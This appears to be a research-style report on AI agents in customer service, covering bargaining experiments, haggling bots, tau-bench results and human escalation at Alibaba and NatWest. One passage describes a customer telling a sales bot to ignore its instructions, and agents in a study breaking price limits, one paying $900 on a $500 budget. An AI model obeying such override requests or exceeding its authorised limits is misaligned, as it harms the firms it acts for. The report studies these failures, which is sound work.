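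These were imagined negotiations. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, instead had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain for money in real time, either with each other or with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Two players divided 100 points in up to three stages:

1. Player 1 offers Player 2 a share of the points.
2. If Player 2 refuses, Player 2 makes a counteroffer.
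3. If Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a final offer. If Player 2 refuses again, both get nothing.

With each new stage, Player 1's points keep only 0.6 of their value and Player 2's only 0.4. If both players care only about their own earnings, we can find the best opening offer by working backward from stage 3. In that stage, Player 2 would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 could keep about 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Player 1 would therefore accept 60 points in stage 2, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That leaves Player 2 with 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16, so Player 1 can open by offering 16 and keep 84.

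People and the AI were both much more generous than this. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Player 2 can't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 in the next stage. When participants refused the AI in the basic version of the game, they asked on average to keep about 81 points, worth about 32. They gave up at least 8 points, perhaps because they thought the offer was unfair or because they misjudged the cost of delay.

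Fu and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, with 26 participants in each. In the first, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with the AI, and its points went to nobody. In the third, the AI's points could go to a person, because half the time a participant's pay depended on what an AI agent had earned against someone else. Everyone played ten rounds, with roles assigned at random.

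| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI, whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer from a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average earnings of a person who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average earnings of a person who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Rounds with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

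Participants offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, even when the AI's points could go to a person. When they received an unequal offer, their response did not detectably depend on whether it came from a person or the AI. This doesn't contradict the experiment with 10 cents, because most people will accept 40 per cent no matter who offers it.

People were more willing to accept unequal offers when the AI's points could go to a person. Customers might likewise be more lenient with a bot that bargains for an individual seller than with one that bargains for a large company, though the experiment did not test this. The result is also less certain than it looks because it rests on a comparison of 18 refusals with 3, and the statistical test treated each decision as independent although the same 26 people made several each. A few participants who refused repeatedly could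 account for much of the difference.

Fu and colleagues describe the AI as more generous than people in its counteroffers, which averaged 58 to 59 points. But a purely self-interested Player 2 would offer nearly the same amount, 60 points.

The results also suggest that it matters who names a price first. In Shen and Jin's studies, people believed the algorithm could price things accurately, so they took its offer as evidence of value. In the Osaka game, there was no market value, and people offered the machine less. A shop's bot might therefore do better by naming a price than by asking the customer to bid first. None of these studies compared the two approaches.

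### Bargaining bots in use

Several firms already use software to haggle with customers. Nibble, a British start-up, sells a chatbot that negotiates with online shoppers. According to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360, the American furniture shop Industry West put a "Negotiate Price" button on most of its product pages and set a maximum discount for each product. If the shopper and the bot agree on a price, the shopper gets a discount code that expires within 48 hours.

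Of the shoppers who started a negotiation, 28 per cent reached an agreement, and 11 per cent of those bought, which is about 31 sales per 1,000 negotiations. The average discount was below the 20 per cent the shop already offered new customers for their email address. These figures show that people will haggle with a bot, but not that the bot increased sales, because some of the buyers might have paid full price. The shop could test this by hiding the negotiation button from a random half of its visitors and comparing sales.

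On Xianyu, a Chinese resale site, the seller is usually an individual who may be busy when a buyer writes. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that bargains for these sellers, thousands of whom tested it. One part identifies the buyer's offer, since "$200" and "20% off" may mean the same price. Another chooses the next move, such as a counteroffer or a refusal. A third picks a price within set limits, and a language model then writes the message.

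The full system reached a deal in 69.3 per cent of test conversations, compared with 55.3 per cent for a basic language model. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each conversation had produced a deal, so these are not recorded sales. The agent was not very good at holding out for a high price. Kong and colleagues measured how far the deal price was above the seller's minimum, as a share of the gap between the minimum and the list price. The average was 15.4 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the basic model. An item listed at 100 yuan with a minimum of 60 would therefore sell for about 66 yuan, or about 69 if the average counts failed negotiations as zero. Both prices are much closer to the minimum than to the list price. The main benefit to sellers may be that the agent answers promptly and closes deals.

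Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, so the machine acts for the buyer. Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* describes its use in 2023 for smaller contracts for equipment. Deals took days instead of weeks, Walmart saved 3 per cent on average, and about 75 per cent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* adds that the software reached a deal with 68 per cent of the suppliers it negotiated with.

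Those figures come from Walmart and Pactum, and suppliers who depend on Walmart may hesitate to criticise its software. Suppliers also negotiate often as part of their job and may value a quick answer more than shoppers do. Even so, a case study from Thunderbird, a business school, describes how Walmart and Maersk, a shipping company, had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships and providing enough personal contact when they tried the software.

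### Does haggling need a person?

The strongest evidence that people avoid bargaining with machines comes from *For What It's Worth* (Erlei and colleagues, 2022). In this experiment, 480 participants played a bargaining game in which the recipient of an offer could choose who made it. Fu and colleagues note that many preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI, even when that choice cost them money.

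Shoppers rarely get to choose between a human negotiator and a bot. At Industry West, they can haggle with the bot, pay the listed price or look for a discount code. A preference for a human negotiator matters less to a shop that would not have offered one anyway, but it could matter a lot to a car dealer whose customers can negotiate in person elsewhere.

When people can't easily avoid the machine, they mostly change their terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this with 2,234 people in groups of three. At least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points, so two could leave the third out. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each one as human or AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less.

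Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29 per cent of that gap to players labelled AI being left out of agreements more often, and 71 per cent to worse terms in the agreements they did join. Players labelled AI were in 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled human. Saying that the AI acted for a human made little detectable difference, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small effect.

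Price negotiation does not always need a person, at least when it concerns a single price within fixed limits. A person is more likely to be needed when a deal involves a long relationship or unusual terms. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets software settle terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. They expect people to keep handling high-stakes strategic negotiations.

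### Happy with a worse deal

A customer can accept a machine's price, and even enjoy the negotiation, without benefiting from it. In an interview with Docusign, Nibble's co-founder Rosie Bailey describes a customer who agrees to 6 per cent off instead of 20 and is happy because it feels like a good deal. On a £500 chair, this customer would pay £470 instead of £400 and still report being satisfied in a survey.

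Whether the bot harmed this customer depends on what they would have paid without it. A customer who would have paid full price saves £30, while one who would have found the 20 per cent code pays £70 more. To judge whether customers benefit, a firm would have to compare what they pay with what similar customers pay when there is no bot.

Garvey told the University of Kentucky that he began his research to learn whether people have a "blind spot" that others could exploit. He and his colleagues ask whether it is right to use AI to overcome customers' resistance to poor offers. One defence is that refusing can hurt the customer, since 10 cents is better than nothing. But sellers have a reason to make fair offers partly because customers sometimes reject unfair ones. If customers are less likely to reject an unfair offer from a machine, a firm that automates can offer everyone less.

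Shen and Jin's results make the objection more serious, because the people who trusted the algorithm's price most came from lower socioeconomic backgrounds and may be least able to afford a higher price. A shop could help by making clear that the bot's price is an opening offer, not an estimate of the item's worth, but this would probably reduce its profit.

Customers can also send software to bargain for them. CarEdge, an American car-buying service, told Fortune (2025) that its agent saves users more than $1,000 on average. In China, shoppers have used Alibaba's AI model Qwen to ask for discounts so often that one store asked them to stop, according to Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* (2026). Such agents save time and can keep asking, but Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest that people may offer less to a buyer they believe is an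 AI.

### Concessions the firm did not intend

Firms can also lose money if their software agrees to a price that nobody authorised. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models trade products such as cars and electronics with one another. Sellers had instructions never to go below the wholesale cost, and buyers never to exceed their budget, but some sellers and some buyers broke these limits. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an agent with a budget of $500 agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

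The models in that study, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A firm can avoid relying on that improvement by keeping the price limit outside the language model, as Kong and colleagues did. Other software then checks or chooses every price, so a customer who gets the model to agree to a ridiculous discount still can't get it. This matters because the firm may have to honour what its bot promises, as Air Canada did. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes an Eve Sleep customer who told Nibble to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. Nibble refused, and he eventually paid £870.

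A fixed limit on the bot's discounts doesn't stop customers from finding out what the limit is. After the Eve Sleep customer posted about his discount, others compared results, and one got the price down to £862. He expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price. If they did, the maximum discount could become the normal one. For a shop selling 1,000 chairs at £500 each, an increase in the average discount from 12 to 20 per cent would cost £40,000, even if every discount stayed within the bot's limit.

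## Which requests can automated agents complete correctly today?

In tests on simulated service desks, leading AI agents complete most retail, airline and phone-support requests, but only about half of the requests at a simulated bank. Researchers give different agents the same requests and inspect the results. These tests are the best evidence on whether agents do the work correctly, which is a separate question from whether customers accept them.

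### How tau-bench tests a service agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, known as tau-bench. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with four parts:

- A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.
- A written policy tells the agent what it may do. For example, it may exchange an order only after delivery.
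- Tools let the agent look up records and change them.
- When the conversation ends, a program compares the firm's database with the one correct result.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64.

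An agent passes if the outcome is right, whatever course the conversation takes. This makes grading quick and consistent, but an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

Later versions of τ-bench added harder settings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, τ²-bench (2025) added phone support, where the customer also has to act, and τ³-bench (March 2026) added corrected tasks, voice conversations and a banking setting.

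### One success or eight in a row

An agent that succeeds once may fail when the next customer words the same request differently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all *k* attempts, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

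The similarly named measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent, it is almost 100 per cent over eight attempts. Chen and colleagues mistakenly define pass^k this way, although they use neither measure in their own results.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50 per cent.

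Pass^8, the share of tasks an agent completes eight times in a row, also helps to show whether failures are scattered or concentrated. An agent that always completes nine tasks and always fails a tenth averages 90 per cent on a single attempt, and its pass^8 is also 90 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of retail tasks on one attempt and about 25 per cent eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. A firm can keep software away from the requests it fails only if those failures are concentrated in particular types of request.

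### Scores in late 2026

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, tested 18 models on a Japanese version of the retail, airline and phone-support tasks. They also ran some of the models in English. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Setting | Claude Fable 5, Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support | 99.4 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
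| Airline | 90.7 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Retail | 84.5 | 83.0 | 81.3 |

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the English airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use, so the agent could pass only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95.1 per cent of attempts on the English airline tasks that needed no repair, but in only 27.8 per cent on those that did. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the test's original 2024 version.

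Simulated customers also cause failures. GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, failed 63 of its 342 Japanese retail attempts. Yano and colleagues used another language model to classify the causes, and it attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test. If this classification is right, the agent caused a failure in only about 7 per cent of attempts.

The original scoring makes some weak models look excellent because it leaves out attempts that repeatedly end in an empty or unusable reply. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3 per cent on the English airline tasks under those rules, but 28.7 per cent when Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures.

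At least one model can complete nearly all phone support requests in testing, even allowing for this flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 99.1 per cent on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, and 98.2 per cent under the corrected rules.

### The bank remains hard

In the retail and airline tests, the agent receives the policy at the start. In the banking test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), it has to find the rules among 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that real firms also have internal rules that models did not see in training.

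The best agent in Shi and colleagues' March tests completed 25.5 per cent of the 97 tasks on one attempt, and no agent completed more than 13.4 per cent four times in a row. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was only 39.7 per cent even when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents.

Several of the failures began with requests that sound simple:

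- A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assume that this means credit cards and never check the other accounts. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching accounted for about 23 per cent of failures.
- A customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead follow the order in which the customer mentioned the two requests.
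- A customer says that the bank has approved all their disputes and asks for the money. Many agents pay without checking, even though the system shows that a dispute is still under review.

By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3 per cent. This is about double the best result in March, though the two sets of tests may differ in detail. The ranking may not include the newest flagship models, because the company's main index does not include the banking test, according to its *AI Model Evaluations*.

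### Linked actions rather than complicated language

The dispute and the credit limit are another example of operational coupling, the linked demands that make a conditional exchange hard. Chen and colleagues looked for it in τ²-bench by having a language model read transcripts of an ordinary agent at work. The model marked a task as conflicted if it involved any of the following:

- several linked changes
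- requests that policy could not satisfy together
- a customer who changed their mind after the agent proposed an action
- a restriction that emerged late
- a fallback instruction

The model ignored the length of the conversation. It marked 61 of 114 retail tasks and 20 of 50 airline tasks.

Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. This is more lenient than pass^4. An agent with a 90 per cent chance on each run would pass about 95 per cent of the time by this rule, but would succeed in all four runs only 66 per cent of the time. An ordinary agent built on Gemini 3.5 produced these results on the conflicted retail tasks:

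| Main difficulty | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback instructions | 17 | 11 |
| Customer changes the request at confirmation | 10 | 4 |
| Details the agent must find in the records | 11 | 9 |
| Several orders or changes | 15 | 8 |
| Limits on price, payment or product | 8 | 5 |

The agent did worst when customers changed their minds, although the small numbers make the ranking uncertain. The evidence that coupling makes requests harder is stronger. In four of the five combinations of agent, simulated customer and setting, ordinary agents passed a clearly smaller share of conflicted tasks than of other tasks. With ChatGPT 5.5, for example, the pass rates in retail were 79 per cent for conflicted tasks and 91 per cent for others, and for the airline they were 55 and 87 per cent. However, Chen and colleagues didn't vary how complicated the customer's language was, so they can't rule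 out that it matters.

### "Exchange it if available, otherwise refund me"

Chen and colleagues built a system that takes extra care only with coupled requests. After each customer message, a router (a short prompt to the same language model) labels the conversation simple or complex. Once the label is complex, the agent can raise conflicts with the customer and must check every change to the records before making it, for the rest of the conversation.

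Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes for a size 9 if the shop has one, and otherwise wants a refund. The system would handle the request like this:

1. The router sees the fallback instruction and chooses the careful path.
2. The agent identifies the customer, finds the order and checks that the shoes have arrived.
3. It looks up whether size 9 is in stock. Until it knows, it must keep both options open. In tau-bench, an order can be returned or exchanged only once, so starting a refund too early would rule out the exchange.
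4. If the shoes are in stock, the agent proposes the exchange and confirms how the customer will pay any difference. If not, it proposes the refund.
5. Before changing the record, it checks that it has the right order, shoes and payment method, that it has respected the customer's conditions, and that the change won't block anything else the customer wants.
6. It then makes the change, corrects it, asks the customer a question or cancels the action.

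The ordinary agent failed a similar task. A customer returning two orders wanted each refund to go to the other order's payment method or, if that wasn't allowed, to the original one. The agent tried to carry out the first choice and lost track of the fallback. On the careful path, the agent recognised that policy ruled out the first choice and refunded each order to its original payment method.

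### Results of the extra checks

The table shows how many tasks passed with the ordinary agent and then with the new system. The last column is the total minus the conflicted tasks.

| Setting, agent and simulated customer | All tasks | Conflicted tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 with Gemini 2.5 | 67 → 74 of 114 | 37 → 45 of 61 | 30 → 29 of 53 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5 with Gemini 2.5 | 96 → 89 of 114 | 48 → 53 of 61 | 48 → 36 of 53 |
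| Retail, Gemini 3.5 with Gemini 3.5 | 89 → 93 of 114 | 41 → 45 of 61 | 48 → 48 of 53 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.5 with Gemini 2.5 | 34 → 39 of 50 | 9 → 13 of 20 | 25 → 26 of 30 |
| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5 with Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 42 of 50 | 11 → 13 of 20 | 26 → 29 of 30 |

The new system passed more conflicted tasks every time, but with ChatGPT 5.5 in retail it passed 12 fewer of the other tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks can dilute or mask the benefit in the total, which could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. The careful path doesn't explain the loss either, because they report that the router sent none of the other retail tasks down it. Either another part of the system harmed routine requests, or results vary a lot by chance, in which case some of the gains may also be due to chance.

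The retail router also missed most of the conflicted requests, choosing the careful path in only 29 of the 244 runs of conflicted tasks in the table's first combination. The airline results test the careful path better, because the router chose it in all 80 runs of conflicted tasks with the Gemini 3.5 agent. The number of conflicted tasks passed rose from 9 to 13 of 20, which is encouraging, but 20 tasks is a small sample.

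In most of the retail runs that took the careful path, the request looked routine at first. The conflict appeared only when the agent found, for example, that an item was out of stock. This is another problem for Xu and colleagues' advice to sort customers with a few opening questions.

The extra checks also take time. In eight retail tasks that went from failing to passing, the example conversations averaged 74 seconds, compared with 36 for the ordinary agent.

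### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the 165 original tau-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and tended to give all the details at once. A real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to find out the rest.

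An agent's pass rate also depends on which model plays the customer. In Chen and colleagues' retail tests, replacing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3.5 as the simulated customer raised the ordinary agent's pass rate from 58.8 to 78.1 per cent, a larger gain than the new system achieved in any full set of tasks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that a simulated customer can reveal information too early, invent facts or stop too soon without changing the agent's score.

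Success rates also differ between groups of customers, which a single average doesn't show. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o with real people in the United States. It succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. GPT-4o is old, so the gap may be smaller with current models, but a test with one standard customer wouldn't detect a gap.

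People also disagreed with the automatic grader. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. They judged 33 per cent of the conversations that the grader marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement may come from faulty answer keys, and some from mistakes participants did not notice.

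The tests mainly measure reasoning under a fixed policy, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent can calm someone who is really angry or judge when to make an exception.

### What feels hard and what is hard

A request can seem difficult to a customer and be easy for an automated agent, or the other way round. The columns in this table are based on the test results, but the rows are rough judgements because none of the tests measured how complex customers thought their requests were.

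| | Usually easy for the agent | Harder for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels easy to the customer** | "Where is my order?" | "Exchange it if available, otherwise refund me" |
| **Feels hard to the customer** | "My phone won't connect to the internet" | "Which combination of accounts would earn me the most interest?" |

The phone problem may involve settings the customer has never heard of, but agents now solve nearly all such problems in the tests. The interest question is hard for both customers and agents because the best answer depends on how several products interact. In Shi and colleagues' tests, many agents chose a promotional bonus over an account with a higher basic rate.

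The customer with the phone problem might ask for a person unnecessarily and lose some time. The customer who wants the exchange faces a greater risk of an error that nobody notices at the time, because the request sounds simple and gives them little reason to ask for a person or check the result.

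## When should a person take over, and does it work?

AI agents still get some requests wrong, including ones that sound simple, so a firm that uses them needs employees who can step in. Escalation is the decision that a person should take over a conversation, and handover is the transfer itself. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a large experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site.

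### The experiment at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to use an AI agent from 15 August, while the other 345 worked without it until the end of the month. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the first and second halves of August. This removes lasting differences between workers and the effects of events that affected everyone, such as a sale.

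Alibaba classed every chat as suitable or unsuitable for AI, whether the AI agent started it or a person handled it throughout. Suitable chats, 5.8 per cent of the total, raised standard issues that the AI agent could settle by following the company's written procedures. The researchers could therefore compare suitable chats across the two groups.

In the AI group, the agent answered the suitable chats while a worker supervised it and handled the unsuitable ones. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities. Either program could escalate a chat, and the worker could also take over at any time. Whoever took over finished the conversation.

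In one example, a customer paid 653 for an order but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent checked the refund and replied that it had gone through without a problem. The worker who took over found that the refund excluded a service fee, and refunded the rest.

### Faster service and lower ratings

With the AI agent, suitable chats became about 15 per cent shorter, and customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives the reduction in duration as 16.8 per cent, but that is the change in the logarithm of duration, and e^(−0.168) is about 0.845.)

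The retrial rate, here the share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days, rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. This change was not statistically detectable, as the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. The retrial rate also misses customers who gave up without contacting Taobao again.

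Meanwhile, the same workers did better on the unsuitable chats, which they handled themselves. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.091 points, and the chats became 1.8 per cent shorter. The researchers attribute this to attention, because workers with the AI agent switched away from these chats less often. But they spent only about six seconds less away from each chat, compared with an average of 213 seconds. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on unsuitable chats, whereas pay for suitable ones depended only on their number. Workers therefore had a reason to put any spare effort into the unsuitable chats.

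The small gain applied to far more chats than the large loss. Weighting each effect by its share of chats gives 0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412, or a net gain of about 0.06 points. This is close to the researchers' measured gain of 0.055 across all chats, which was not statistically significant. If both effects stayed the same size, the net effect would turn negative once the AI agent handled more than about 18 per cent of chats. The benefit to other chats might grow as the agent took on more work, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

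### What happened after an escalation

To see when human help worked, the researchers matched 11,069 chats that the AI agent had started with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone. They matched on the type of issue, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the histories of the customer and worker. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their matches, with durations converted from logarithms:

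| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Software escalated an emotional problem | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker took over before the software reacted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower, but uncertain | 0.52 lower |
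| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No detectable change | 0.86 lower |

Workers took over 65 per cent of the chats that the agent started, even though Alibaba had picked these as suitable for it. The agent finished only about 2 per cent of all its supervisors' chats on its own.

At Alibaba, human help worked well for technical problems. Customers transferred to a person after a technical failure waited longer than those who had dealt with a person from the start, but their ratings were not detectably lower. Kagan and colleagues, however, found that people avoid a service that might transfer them.

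### Where the lost ratings came from

Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating shows how much it contributed to the overall loss:

- Technical escalations: 0.441 × −0.007 ≈ −0.003
- Emotional escalations: 0.086 × −0.928 ≈ −0.080
- Takeovers by workers: 0.123 × −0.524 ≈ −0.064
- Chats the AI agent finished alone: 0.350 × −0.858 ≈ −0.300

The total is about −0.45, close to the −0.412 that the researchers measured directly. About two thirds of it comes from chats that nobody escalated. Weighting by the number of rated chats instead lowers that share to 62 per cent, because customers were more likely to leave a rating after an emotional escalation.

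Customers therefore gave the agent lower ratings even for standard requests that it seems to have resolved about as often as a person would, in roughly half the time. Of the chats it finished alone, 73 per cent were about payments and only 3 per cent about problems after a sale. If customers accept automation for simple requests, they should be happiest with it for standard ones like these.

The researchers suggest that customers disliked the agent's communication style, but they did not test this. Suspicion of cost-cutting could also have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole loss of 0.86 points. That loss is about a quarter of the site's average rating of 3.57, while the penalty for a robot in the coffee-shop experiment was under 9 per cent.

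Chats were not randomly assigned to the four groups, which affects the estimates in different directions. The chats the AI agent finished alone were probably easy, whereas their matches included some that turned out to be hard. That should have favoured the agent, so the true penalty may be larger than 0.86. But a customer who became angry with the agent might also have become angry with a person, and a calm first message would not have revealed this. Part of the 0.93-point loss after emotional escalations may therefore be unrelated to AI.

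Only 17 per cent of chats received a rating, and customers with strong feelings may have been more likely to leave one. The system also dates from 2024. A newer agent would probably need fewer technical escalations, but it might not get higher ratings on the kinds of chats the old one could already complete.

### Why angry customers were harder to help

Workers did less after an emotional escalation, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation and 9.9 when they had chosen to take over. The researchers also had a language model score the transcripts. By its scores, workers took the initiative in 44 per cent of chats after emotional escalations, compared with 57 or 58 per cent in the other two groups. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but their empathy scores were about the same.

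The researchers link this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe effort makes no difference, but they did not ask the workers what they thought. The pay scheme may have made the problem worse, since workers earned no quality bonus for rescuing one of these chats.

Timing probably mattered too. The software usually detected frustration late in a chat, after several failed exchanges, while workers who chose to step in did so earlier. Chats with emotional escalations had retrial rates 6.0 points higher than their matches, while chats that workers chose to take over had rates 3.2 points lower. That gap of about 9 points is more than three standard errors from zero. The difference in ratings, 0.40 points, is 1.6 standard errors from zero and could be due to chance.

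This is reasonable evidence that stepping in early prevents repeat contacts, but workers may have taken over the chats they thought they could resolve. A firm could test this by randomly varying how much frustration its software must detect before it alerts a worker. Customers in other studies also preferred early handovers that they chose themselves.

Another option, which Alibaba did not test, is to have some employees only supervise AI agents. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary service work. The firm might also lose the improvement in other chats that occurred when the same workers did both jobs.

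### Requests for a person

The simplest trigger for an escalation is a customer asking for one, but a firm still has to define what counts as providing a person. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checks that software can run, includes a strict definition. A reply counts as an escalation if it does one of the following:

- transfers the customer to a live employee
- opens a ticket for a human specialist
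- promises that a person will get in touch
- links directly to a live chat with a person

Giving the customer a phone number or an email address does not count as escalation. A separate check uses the whole conversation to judge whether escalation was warranted. An agent fails if it escalates needlessly or doesn't escalate when it should.

Some automated agents in use might not meet this definition. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. If a customer wants to end the chat or shows signs of vulnerability, the agent directs them elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. A customer who has just lost their savings may then have to wait in another queue and explain everything again.

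Firms may also want to avoid transferring everyone who types "agent". The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) records requests for a person and attempts to clarify the problem, then applies fixed rules to decide whether to transfer the customer. This could prevent accidental transfers, but a firm could also use it to wear customers down. The record resets when the subject changes, so a customer who raises a second problem might have to ask for a person again.

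### Anger and vulnerability

The NatWest agent also has to identify customers who need a person but don't ask for one. In tests, more than 90 per cent of the handovers it made were necessary (precision), and it made more than 90 per cent of the necessary handovers (recall).

An agent's precision can be much lower in practice than in a test if few real customers need a handover. Suppose a test contains 100 conversations that need one and 100 that don't. If the agent hands over 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, its precision and recall are both 90 per cent. Now suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 real customers need a handover. With the same error rates, the agent would make 45 necessary handovers and 95 unnecessary ones, so its precision would be 32 per cent. It would also fail to hand over five customers who needed a person.

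Atreya and colleagues tested the handovers with set trigger phrases, but real customers may show distress less directly. Frustration was especially hard to judge. Experts and a language model agreed only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a conversation might frustrate a customer, when random yes-or-no answers would agree 50 per cent of the time.

Software seems to do better at recognising anger that a customer has already expressed. In the Alibaba study, the researchers' language model rated customers' mood on a five-point scale, and 87 per cent of its ratings matched those of human judges. But Alibaba's results suggest that once the anger is obvious, a handover may come too late to repair the damage.

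### Low confidence

An AI agent could also escalate when it is unsure of the answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, calculate how sure it should be before acting alone. If an employee's help costs £5 and a wrong refund costs £50, an agent with a probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of £50(1 − *p*) when it acts alone. This is less than £5 only when *p* is above 90 per cent. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). If an error cost only £10, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

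The formula helps only if the agent accurately estimates how often it is right. In the example, an agent that overestimates its chances by 10 points would issue refunds when its true chance of being right was only 82 per cent, with an expected loss of £9 to avoid a £5 escalation. The formula also assumes that the employee can fix the problem for a fixed cost, but Alibaba's workers found it harder to help once the customer was angry.

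DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case, then measured the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 92 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimated thresholds were above 100 per cent. When the models had to estimate accuracy themselves, they were overconfident in 66 per cent of the comparisons.

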